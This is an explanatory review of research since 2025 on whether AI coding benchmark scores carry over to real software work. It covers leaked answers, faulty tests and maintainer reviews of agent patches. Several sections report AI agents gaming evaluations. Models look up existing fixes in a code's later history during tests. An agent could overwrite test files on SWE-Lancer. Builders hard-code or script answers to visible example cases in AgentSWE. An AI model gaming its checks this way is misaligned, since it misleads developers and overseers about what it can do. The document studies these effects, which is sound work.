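# Whether high AI benchmark scores carried over to real work: the evidence since 2025

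## What the skeptics claimed about benchmarks, and what would show them right

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers often have little other evidence. Scores rose quickly during 2023 and 2024. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, the best model solved about 2% of the tasks when Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *SWE-bench* (2023). By August 2024 the best systems solved 20%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

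Benchmark gains did not show whether people could get useful work out of AI systems at anything like the same rate, and skeptics held that the gains overstated what the systems could do. At first neither side had much evidence, because few researchers had tried the systems on paid work or in working offices. From 2025 onward, many researchers ran trials with professionals, asked experts to review AI output, built benchmarks from paid jobs and examined company records. Interpreting their results requires some knowledge of how benchmarks are scored, what exactly the skeptics claimed, and what else could make a system do worse at work than on a test.

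### How a benchmark produces a score

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) describe a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a research community has adopted as its shared way of comparing methods. The metric turns many separate successes and failures into one number, typically the percentage of tasks completed successfully. Burnell and colleagues (2023) point out that averaging results this way makes it hard to find the situations in which a system fails.

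SWE-bench is a good example of how benchmark tasks are selected. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular software projects written in Python. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which a reviewer accepts or sends back. They kept accepted requests that fixed a reported problem and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests and kept only the requests where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks.

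One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The AI system receives this report and the code from before a human fixed the bug, but not the tests. It edits the files to produce a patch. An automated grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The tests that failed before the human fix must now pass; here they check that kernS returns the right expression. The tests that already passed must still pass, so a patch that breaks something else gets no credit. The task counts as solved if every test passes, and nobody reads the code.

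The system doing the work is usually an agent, an AI model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or browser. Its scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. The standard scaffold in *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the output and acts again. A score depends heavily on the scaffold as well as the model. OpenAI reports that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one.

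OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench released the Verified version in August 2024, because many of the original tasks looked unfair. Ninety-three software developers screened 1,699 of them, with three developers on each task. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. In one case, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the tests demanded a warning in an exact wording that appeared nowhere in the problem report. OpenAI kept 500 tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 33.2% on them with the best scaffold, against 16% on the original set. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the jump, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. So the first big repair of this benchmark suggested that scores had been too low. (It was not the last word: Epoch AI now labels the Verified set flawed as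 well.)

### The skeptics' case at the end of 2024

The best-known skeptics were the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher François Chollet. Their views differed, but between them they made five claims: that contamination inflates scores, that graders check too little, that ability does not extend to messy work, that economic value will not follow, and that the gains reflect no general ability and will stall.

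Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. The best early evidence came from Codeforces, a website of programming contests. Horace He noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor followed this up in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before September 5, 2021, the month its training data ended, and none from after September 12. Memorization is the obvious explanation. This doesn't show that OpenAI's published Codeforces result was too high, because the company had used recent problems and GPT-4 had done badly on them. Most of the other exams that OpenAI gave GPT-4 were publicly available, and Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to split their questions by date, so contamination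 remained a reasonable suspicion there. The bar exam was the exception, because OpenAI had apparently used a new one. On SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues found little difference for most models between tasks from before and after 2023, though OpenAI later warned that the tasks had probably been in models' training data. Writing new tasks and measuring how far scores fall would test for contamination, though it takes a lot of work.

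A model can also answer a test question well because its training data included near copies of it. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) took an exam question that ChatGPT had answered very well, reworded it to test the same concept, and got an incoherent answer. Examples like this go out of date quickly. A commenter under the AI Snake Oil post reported that the newer GPT-4 answered Mitchell's version correctly every time. But Mitchell also found a variant of a physical reasoning test that GPT-4 failed.

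Skeptics were not the only ones to say that benchmark graders check too little. Jimenez and colleagues wrote in their own paper that passing tests could not guarantee reliable code, since the models' solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones. Patches from Claude 2, their best model, averaged about 20 lines, while human patches for the same tasks averaged 44. Shorter code is not necessarily worse, but many of the human patches also improved the surrounding structure and prevented later problems, which the tests did not measure. Mitchell gives a more serious example from medicine, in which an image classifier that seemed able to spot malignant skin tumors relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler. Counting right answers cannot reveal this kind of flaw. If graders do check too little, people who review such work for a living should reject much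 of what passes.

The claim about messy work starts from the remark in *AI Snake Oil* that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Such exams reward subject knowledge, language models' greatest strength, and neglect practical skills. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gave firmer evidence from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. The top agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, but its developers had written in rules for the particular tasks. For instance, STeP found a Reddit user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the web address, which fails if the site changes its address format. Held-out tasks, which developers never see, would expose such shortcuts, but only five of 17 agent benchmarks had or planned suitable ones.

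The same paper also gives a reason that benchmarks might understate how well agents do at real work. Agent benchmarks leave the system on its own, whereas a person at work would correct it. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's score on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. In 2024 nobody had enough data to say whether real work would turn out harder or easier than the benchmarks.

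The main text on economic value is *Is AI progress slowing down?* from December 2024, in which Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor (2024) call the connection between better capabilities and economic impact extremely weak. A system that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to work unsupervised; they ask the reader to imagine a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. Companies then need years to build products, and customers need longer still to adopt them. The technology of the web had mostly settled by the mid-1990s, but its applications took another decade or two. This argument accepts that the abilities are real, and it could be right even if every benchmark score was accurate. Flat productivity figures would therefore support it but would not show whether the benchmarks were contaminated.

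Testing the economic claim takes more care than testing the others, because keen or skilled workers may take up AI tools first. A simple comparison of users with non-users would then mostly reflect differences between the workers. A randomized trial avoids this by assigning the AI tool to people or tasks at random. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are otherwise alike, so a clear difference in results comes from the tool. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor called for studies of professionals doing their own jobs with AI help.

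The deepest claim is that broad benchmarks don't measure the general abilities they are named after. Raji and colleagues compare these benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to display everything in the whole wide world. They question the benchmarks' construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The tasks in GLUE, a benchmark of "general language understanding", were chosen from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of its makers' colleagues. Doing well on those tasks is an achievement, but no theory links it to understanding language. Mitchell's *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024) offers the same point as a mantra, that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same as beating them at the ability.

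Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a known task proves little, because enough training data can produce it, and that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. He designed his ARC puzzles to measure this. The most difficult result for this part of the skeptics' case before 2025 came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model scored above 75% on the puzzles, far beyond earlier language models. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks, but denied that it had reached general intelligence.

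Marcus forecast a stall. In a 2022 essay, he argued that the steady improvement from larger models was an observed regularity that might stop at any time. Narayanan and colleagues, also skeptics, thought it was too early to declare that approach dead, and expected short-term gains, possibly rapid ones, from letting models compute for longer on each answer. Whether progress stalls is also a separate question from whether models have general ability, because narrow skills can keep improving as long as developers train for them, and a fairly general system can still plateau. The forecast, at least, could be tested by waiting, and several skeptics put dates on their predictions from 2025 onward.

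### Three senses of carrying over

Suppose one system scores 40% on a benchmark and its successor scores 80%. In an office, people find the older system's work good enough on 15% of comparable tasks and the newer system's on 30%. The benchmark ranked the two systems correctly but greatly overstated their success at work, so a manager who relied on the newer system's score would expect 80% and get 30%. The benchmark matched the relative improvement, since both figures doubled, but not the absolute improvement, since the score rose by 40 percentage points and real success by 15.

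If *b* is the benchmark score and *r* is the success rate in real work, their relationship can be written as *r* = *k* × *b*. In the example, *k* is 0.375 for both systems. As long as *k* stays constant, *b* is a poor estimate of *r*, but both grow by the same percentage. If developers tune their systems to the benchmark, *k* falls, and *r* grows more slowly than *b* in percentage terms. Near the top of the scale, *r* can grow faster than *b*, because *b* cannot pass 100% while *r* can still rise.

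The level of a score is the easiest of the three to get wrong. GPT-4o's score went from 16% to 33.2% only because OpenAI changed which tasks counted. The same score can also be good enough for one job and too low for another. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

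Rankings are more robust than scores, since contamination that affects all models about equally doesn't change their order. But they can still mislead. A high place on the leaderboard for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, was weak evidence of a better agent design. Kapoor and colleagues called GPT-4 again whenever its code failed the example tests, up to five times and with a little more randomness each time. This matched the accuracy of the most elaborate published agents, one of which cost over 50 times as much.

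So a skeptic who says scores exaggerate the level of ability and an optimist who says the trend is real may both be right.

### Other explanations of a gap

A system may do worse at work than on a benchmark because it lacks the necessary ability, but several other causes would produce the same result in a single study. Researchers can tell these causes apart by repeating the study with better models.

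Narrow grading overlaps with the skeptics' complaint, but it may be a less serious problem than they claim. A model may write code that passes the tests but that a reviewer rejects because nobody told the model about the project's rules on style or documentation. In that case, the gap between passing tests and passing review should shrink once the instructions state those rules or developers train models on what reviewers want. If developers keep training only against the tests, the gap could persist through many generations of models.

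Elicitation means the prompting, tools and feedback used to get the best work from a model. If elicitation is weak, the same model should do much better in a better setup, as GPT-4 did when its scaffold changed. Newer models that need less of this help should then narrow the gap between benchmark scores and real work without any effort from the user.

People may also use a capable tool badly, by ignoring its good advice or accepting its bad advice. A clear sign would be an AI system that does better alone than a person does with its help. Users should benefit more from the tool with training and practice. Without that preparation, better models would widen the gap between what the system can do and what its users get from it.

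Bottlenecks elsewhere in a job limit how much a faster tool can speed up the whole. If a tool speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor *s*, the whole job goes faster by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). For example, if a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and a tool makes the writing three times as fast, the whole week's work goes 1.25 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time at all, the factor would be only 1.43, because meetings, testing and review would take as long as before. Better models should therefore produce more and more code and longer queues for review, but little extra finished software, until the other stages speed up too. The widening gap between code written and software finished would seem to support the skeptics, even though it would result from the models getting better at writing code.

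If adoption is lagging, the people and firms that use the tools well should show gains long before national statistics do. National totals should also keep rising for years as late adopters catch up, even if the models stop improving.

Clear standards, a good scaffold, practiced users and no wait for review should not help much if the models lack the ability itself. Even with these, newer models should fail on fresh, realistic tasks about as often as older ones did, while their benchmark scores keep rising.

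## Audits of benchmarks: leaked answers and faulty tests

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified eighteen months after releasing it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark: many of its tests reject correct solutions, and models have seen some of the answers in training.

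### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation. The problem description never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls the function anything else will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description left out. A SymPy task describes one fault in a function, but its tests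 cover three because the original pull request fixed all three. A further 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model, o3, kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, which is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Choosing tasks this way also made overly lenient tests hard to find, because o3 would usually have passed them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites another study, in which lenient tests let agents pass 5.2% of the Verified tasks with incorrect patches.

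OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the correct detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the tests and the human fix, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much new information the replies contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced both for a Django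 task when given only the task's ID. After a hint about a missing username, GPT-5.2 wrote a patch that also checked for a missing password, as the human fix does. The published example for Claude is weaker evidence because the lines it reproduced were old code that the fix deleted, which a model taking the test can read anyway.

So some answers had certainly leaked, but OpenAI did not publish the number of leaked tasks or estimate how many points they added to models' scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) also criticizes OpenAI for not releasing its verdicts on individual tasks. By a rough calculation, a model that did not know the hidden details could score at most 83.6%, assuming it would fail all 82 faulty tasks. By September 2026, leading models scored between 80% and 95%, according to Morph, a software vendor that follows the leaderboards. A model at 95%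 must have passed at least 57 of the faulty tasks. Models may have guessed some of the hidden details, since function names often follow a project's habits, but they probably passed many of these tasks by remembering leaked answers.

### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark as well, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

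An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and explored the code, then a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public set). In the second, five engineers examined each task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

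The audit sorted the faults into four main types. Overly strict tests and underspecified prompts are much the same as the first audit's narrow and wide tests. Misleading prompts point the model toward the wrong behavior. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for one space and the hidden test required two. Low-coverage tests, the fourth type, let incomplete work pass. They were the main fault in 4.1% of all the public tasks (about 30) by the first review's count and 9.4% (about 69) by the engineers'. There may be more, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, and lenient tests produce few failures that would draw attention to them. Even thorough tests check only what the code does, and METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass.

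A model that scores 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro has passed 587 tasks. By the first review's count, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Low-coverage tests can account for only about 30 of those. Some models had looked up the answer in tasks that included the project's later history, which contained the human fix. This differs from contamination because the model finds the answer during the test. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark for this reason in June 2026, according to The Decoder.

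The coding-tool company Cursor studied the problem in the same month. According to gmagazine's summary, one leading model had fetched the existing fix in more than half of its successes, and its score fell by more than ten points when Cursor blocked access to the internet and the code's later history. Newer models did this more than older ones, so some of the apparent progress in writing code was progress in finding existing fixes. Looking up a fix can be sensible at work, but it doesn't help with a fault that nobody has fixed yet. This behavior is fairly easy to prevent. Epoch AI, for example, deletes the later history and blocks network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

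### How opposite errors can cancel

Leaked answers and lenient tests raise scores, while overly strict tests lower them. Suppose three models take a benchmark of 100 tasks, 20 of which have faulty tests that reject any solution written without inside knowledge. Each model can solve the same share of the faulty tasks as of the fair ones, and two have also memorized fixes for some tasks they could not otherwise have solved.

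| Model | Tasks it can solve | Correct solutions rejected | Extra passes from memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 14 | 0 | 56 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

On new tasks with fair tests, models A, B and C would score about 50, 70 and 50. On the benchmark, they score 50, 56 and 60. Model A's score is correct only because the errors in 20 of its 100 results cancel out. The benchmark shrinks B's lead over A from 20 points to six and ranks C first, although C is no more capable than A. If C is A's successor, its developer can announce a ten-point gain that users will never notice.

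Something similar may have happened to GPT-5.5. Running in OpenAI's Codex tool, it scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests that Artificial Analysis used. The Decoder reports that when the firm replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, a set of newly written tasks, GPT-5.5's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and it overtook Claude Opus 4.8. According to VentureBeat, leading models that had scored close together on SWE-bench Pro scored far apart on DeepSWE, with GPT-5.5 sixteen points ahead of the next. Nobody has shown how much of the change came from copied answers and how much from faulty tests or a different mix of tasks.

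Benchmarks for AI agents commonly contain errors that overstate or understate ability. Zhu and colleagues, including the skeptic Sayash Kapoor, tested ten popular ones against a checklist they wrote. In seven, an agent could succeed without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Seven had graders that could mark failures as successes or successes as failures, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

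Faults in a benchmark can substantially raise or lower scores. In the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the grader only checks that the agent has changed nothing. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than one built on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files. These two faults made inflated scores possible, but they do not mean that published scores were wrong by that much. A grader error in KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, did affect real results, overstating the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. OSWorld, a test of computer use, understated performance because websites had changed since its creation. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section and lowered a leading agent's score there by 28 points.

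### Scores on private and unseen tasks

Scale AI also built a set of tasks from 18 private codebases that it acquired from startups. Their answers were never on the public internet, so a model should do worse on these tasks if leaks had inflated its public score. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that in 2025 GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Leaks could explain the lower private scores, but so could the startups' code being harder to work with.

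By September 2026, according to Morph, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both lists, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones. Its private score was nearly three times what Claude Opus 4.1 had scored a year earlier. It was also 84% of its public score, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 65% for GPT-5. Leaked answers are a poor explanation for such rapid progress on the private tasks, because their code was never published. Better scaffolds may have contributed, however, and the private tasks may also have faulty tests, since OpenAI audited only the public ones.

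Scores on other private code are lower. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) has ten tasks from companies' private production code. In one, the agent must repair a billing service that issues every invoice without tax. Each business on the platform handles tax differently, and some customers are exempt. Specific Labs ran each of eight combinations of model and tool eight times on each task. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%. With only ten tasks, a single one can move a score by ten points, so the order of the top few means little. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded about twice as often as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 16.2%. The benchmark has no matching public tasks, so there is no way to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the code being private.

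*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 new change requests for public projects, which practicing engineers wrote for the benchmark. A typical request is 148 words long, and its reference solution typically changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but these figures include partial credit, so they aren't the share of solutions that were complete. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its runs, though Pigott had selected the tasks because they were difficult for the best models. Scoring this well on hard, newly written tasks clearly takes more than remembering old fixes.

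*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger gap between seen and unseen cases. It tested how well coding agents build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The builder gets a written requirement and two example cases, and can test its work on the examples as often as its budget allows. The researchers then run the finished agent on six hidden cases, and an AI judge scores each result from 0 to 100. Five models each tried to build ten agents from scratch. In 11 of the 50 attempts, the last score on the examples was 90 or more, but the agents from those attempts averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

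Contamination does not explain this drop. The hidden cases deliberately covered parts of the requirement that the two examples left out, and many of the agents crashed or ran out of time. Of 270 hidden runs that Wang and colleagues traced, 58% failed basic checks, nearly always for one of those two reasons. One builder had written the two example cases directly into its code. When they rebuilt the agents with more time for each case, the gap narrowed but remained large, with averages of 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases. The builders did not include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-6 Astra.

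Five other AgentSWE tasks allow a cleaner comparison because their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the builder had to improve an existing agent. The improved agents gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some of this gap is expected because the study kept the version that scored highest on the visible cases, and the highest score is often partly luck. But in 14 of 25 attempts, the builder had also fitted the agent to those cases, for instance by having it recognize a type of task from keywords and follow a prepared script. A company that tunes its product to a public benchmark runs the same risk.

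### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A benchmark with fair tests and no leaks can still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences, with 29 experts reading the papers. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness.

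Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is little evidence of how well it handles large ones. The review confirms that Raji and colleagues' 2021 complaint applied well beyond the few benchmarks they discussed. But it mostly records what researchers argued in their papers, and a benchmark can be a good measure even if nobody has defended it. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

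*RealSWE* (Lee, 2026), which is unrelated to Specific Labs' benchmark despite the name, measured the effect of one such mismatch. It found that 88% of real requests to coding agents contain little beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. Lee rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks to resemble real requests without changing the required fix. The solve rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and some models changed places in the ranking. Casual language made little difference compared with missing information, especially about what the user wanted to happen and why. Users could therefore recover much of the loss by adding a sentence or two.

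### How much of the contamination claim survives

The skeptics were right that answers leak into training data and inflate scores on public benchmarks. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic now attach warnings about memorization to their own SWE-bench Pro scores, though they still publish them. It is much less certain how much the leaks raise scores. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between programming problems that closely resembled training data and those that resembled it least. But common kinds of problem are often easier as well, so memorization may not explain the whole gap. Scale AI's comparison of public and private code, which found gaps of five to ten points, has a similar weakness.

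The evidence does not fit the stronger claim that contamination produced most of the gains. Scores on Scale AI's private code rose about as fast as scores on its public tasks, and the best models earn around two-thirds of the available credit on difficult tasks that engineers wrote in 2026. Faulty tests also lowered scores throughout by rejecting correct work, so anyone who discounts scores for leaks should also adjust them upward for those rejections. Distorted rankings may be a more serious problem for anyone choosing between models, because leaks and lookups help some models more than others.

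## Passing the tests versus being accepted by a reviewer

Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. A maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a software project, also cares whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, and comes with its own tests and documentation. In holistic grading, a person judges whether a whole piece of work is good enough to use. This takes far longer than running tests, so most benchmarks don't use it.

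METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran two studies that graded agents' work both by tests and by whether a reviewer would accept it. It had recently found in a randomized trial that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools, even though leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR suspected that the tests didn't measure everything developers need.

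### Eighteen issues from two projects

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, covers 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two projects in that trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, without showing it the tests the developers had written for their own solutions.

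The agent passed all of those tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then reviewed one randomly chosen pull request for each of 15 issues. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge. The researchers sorted the problems into five types and counted the pull requests with each. (Linting means automatic checks for style and common mistakes.)

| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
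|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Inadequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Linting, formatting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other code quality problems | 7 | 2 |

Every pull request had at least three of these problems. Those that passed the tests had about as many problems outside core functionality as those that failed.

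In one case, the agent had to write a function for stdlib-js that cuts up text by visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several codes counts as one. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version. But it was longer, repeated some checks unnecessarily and didn't use an existing function that counts visible characters. It also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

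The four pull requests that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work each on average, a third of the average time developers had spent on the issues. A developer could therefore still save time by using the agent if instructing it and checking its work took less than about 50 minutes. These estimates are rough because METR's staff made them, rather than the projects' developers.

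Four passing pull requests are also too few to show how often working code is unusable as submitted. Even if half of all such pull requests were fit to merge, a random four would all be unfit one time in 16. And both projects are large and mature, with stricter rules on tests and documentation than many companies have.

### 296 pull requests and a human baseline

In a larger METR study, published in March 2026, four real maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

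The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This favored the agents, because inadequate tests had been the most common fault in the August study.

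Reviewers can disagree about the same patch, so a rejection does not always mean the patch is bad. To measure this noise, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the 47 at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so most of the rejected patches came close.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted the merged human patches. A model whose patches were accepted on 34% of the tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. The method assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches about as often as they reject good human ones.

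After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. The standard error of the adjusted gap, which measures how much it might vary by chance, was 2.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Together, the two gaps imply that the five models averaged about 58% by the tests and 33% by the maintainers' adjusted judgment. The ratio of real success to benchmark score, *k*, would then be a little under 0.6.

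The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. There was only one maintainer for pytest, so that person's standards may explain much of the difference.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the human baseline. That baseline rests on 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the agents' adjusted scores too low.

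Faulty tests could also make the gap look larger. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject, but OpenAI's audit found many tests that reject correct solutions. METR checked 27 issues for such cases and found one. Correcting for that rate changed little, though METR had not chosen the 27 issues at random. The true gap may well be smaller than 24 points, but these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

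There is much less evidence that maintainers' scores improved more slowly than test scores. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. When METR kept only models that led the field when released, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores, though that result is also noisy.

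A constant *k* below 1 also makes the maintainers' scores rise more slowly in points, so even a reliable difference of this kind would not show that the benchmark was becoming a worse guide to real work. METR's results are consistent with a constant *k*, so they give little reason to think that the models' progress on the benchmark was illusory.

The gap looks larger when METR converts the scores into a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

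### Poor style, real bugs and second attempts

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying maintainers. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The human patches used for comparison were the final, merged versions. METR thinks better prompting and other elicitation could probably fix many of the remaining problems.

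Whether that is right depends on the main reason the maintainers gave for rejecting each patch. Some patches had poor code quality, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Clearer instructions could plausibly help with those. Other patches broke code elsewhere in the project. The most serious rejections were for core functionality, meaning that the patch passed the tests but did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of its own. An agent that knows the project's style rules can still make these mistakes. A second attempt might correct them, but only after a reviewer has found the bug, and that takes much of the effort the agent was supposed to save.

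The reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests and failed on core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had few more accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious, with more patches passing the tests and being rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. A simple lack of ability would not obviously explain why the failures became less serious.

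GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models, but this barely showed in the test results. It passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks, compared with 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some evidence also suggests that instructions alone are not enough. In the August study, METR prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to run any linting steps the project had, but 11 of the 15 pull requests still had linting, formatting or typing errors.

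Agents do much better in real projects, where people choose their tasks and can correct their work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects on GitHub accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests. These needed revision about as often as human ones, and most rejections were due to circumstances in the project, such as another developer having already made the change. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent pull requests. The rate ranged from 43.0% for GitHub Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex.

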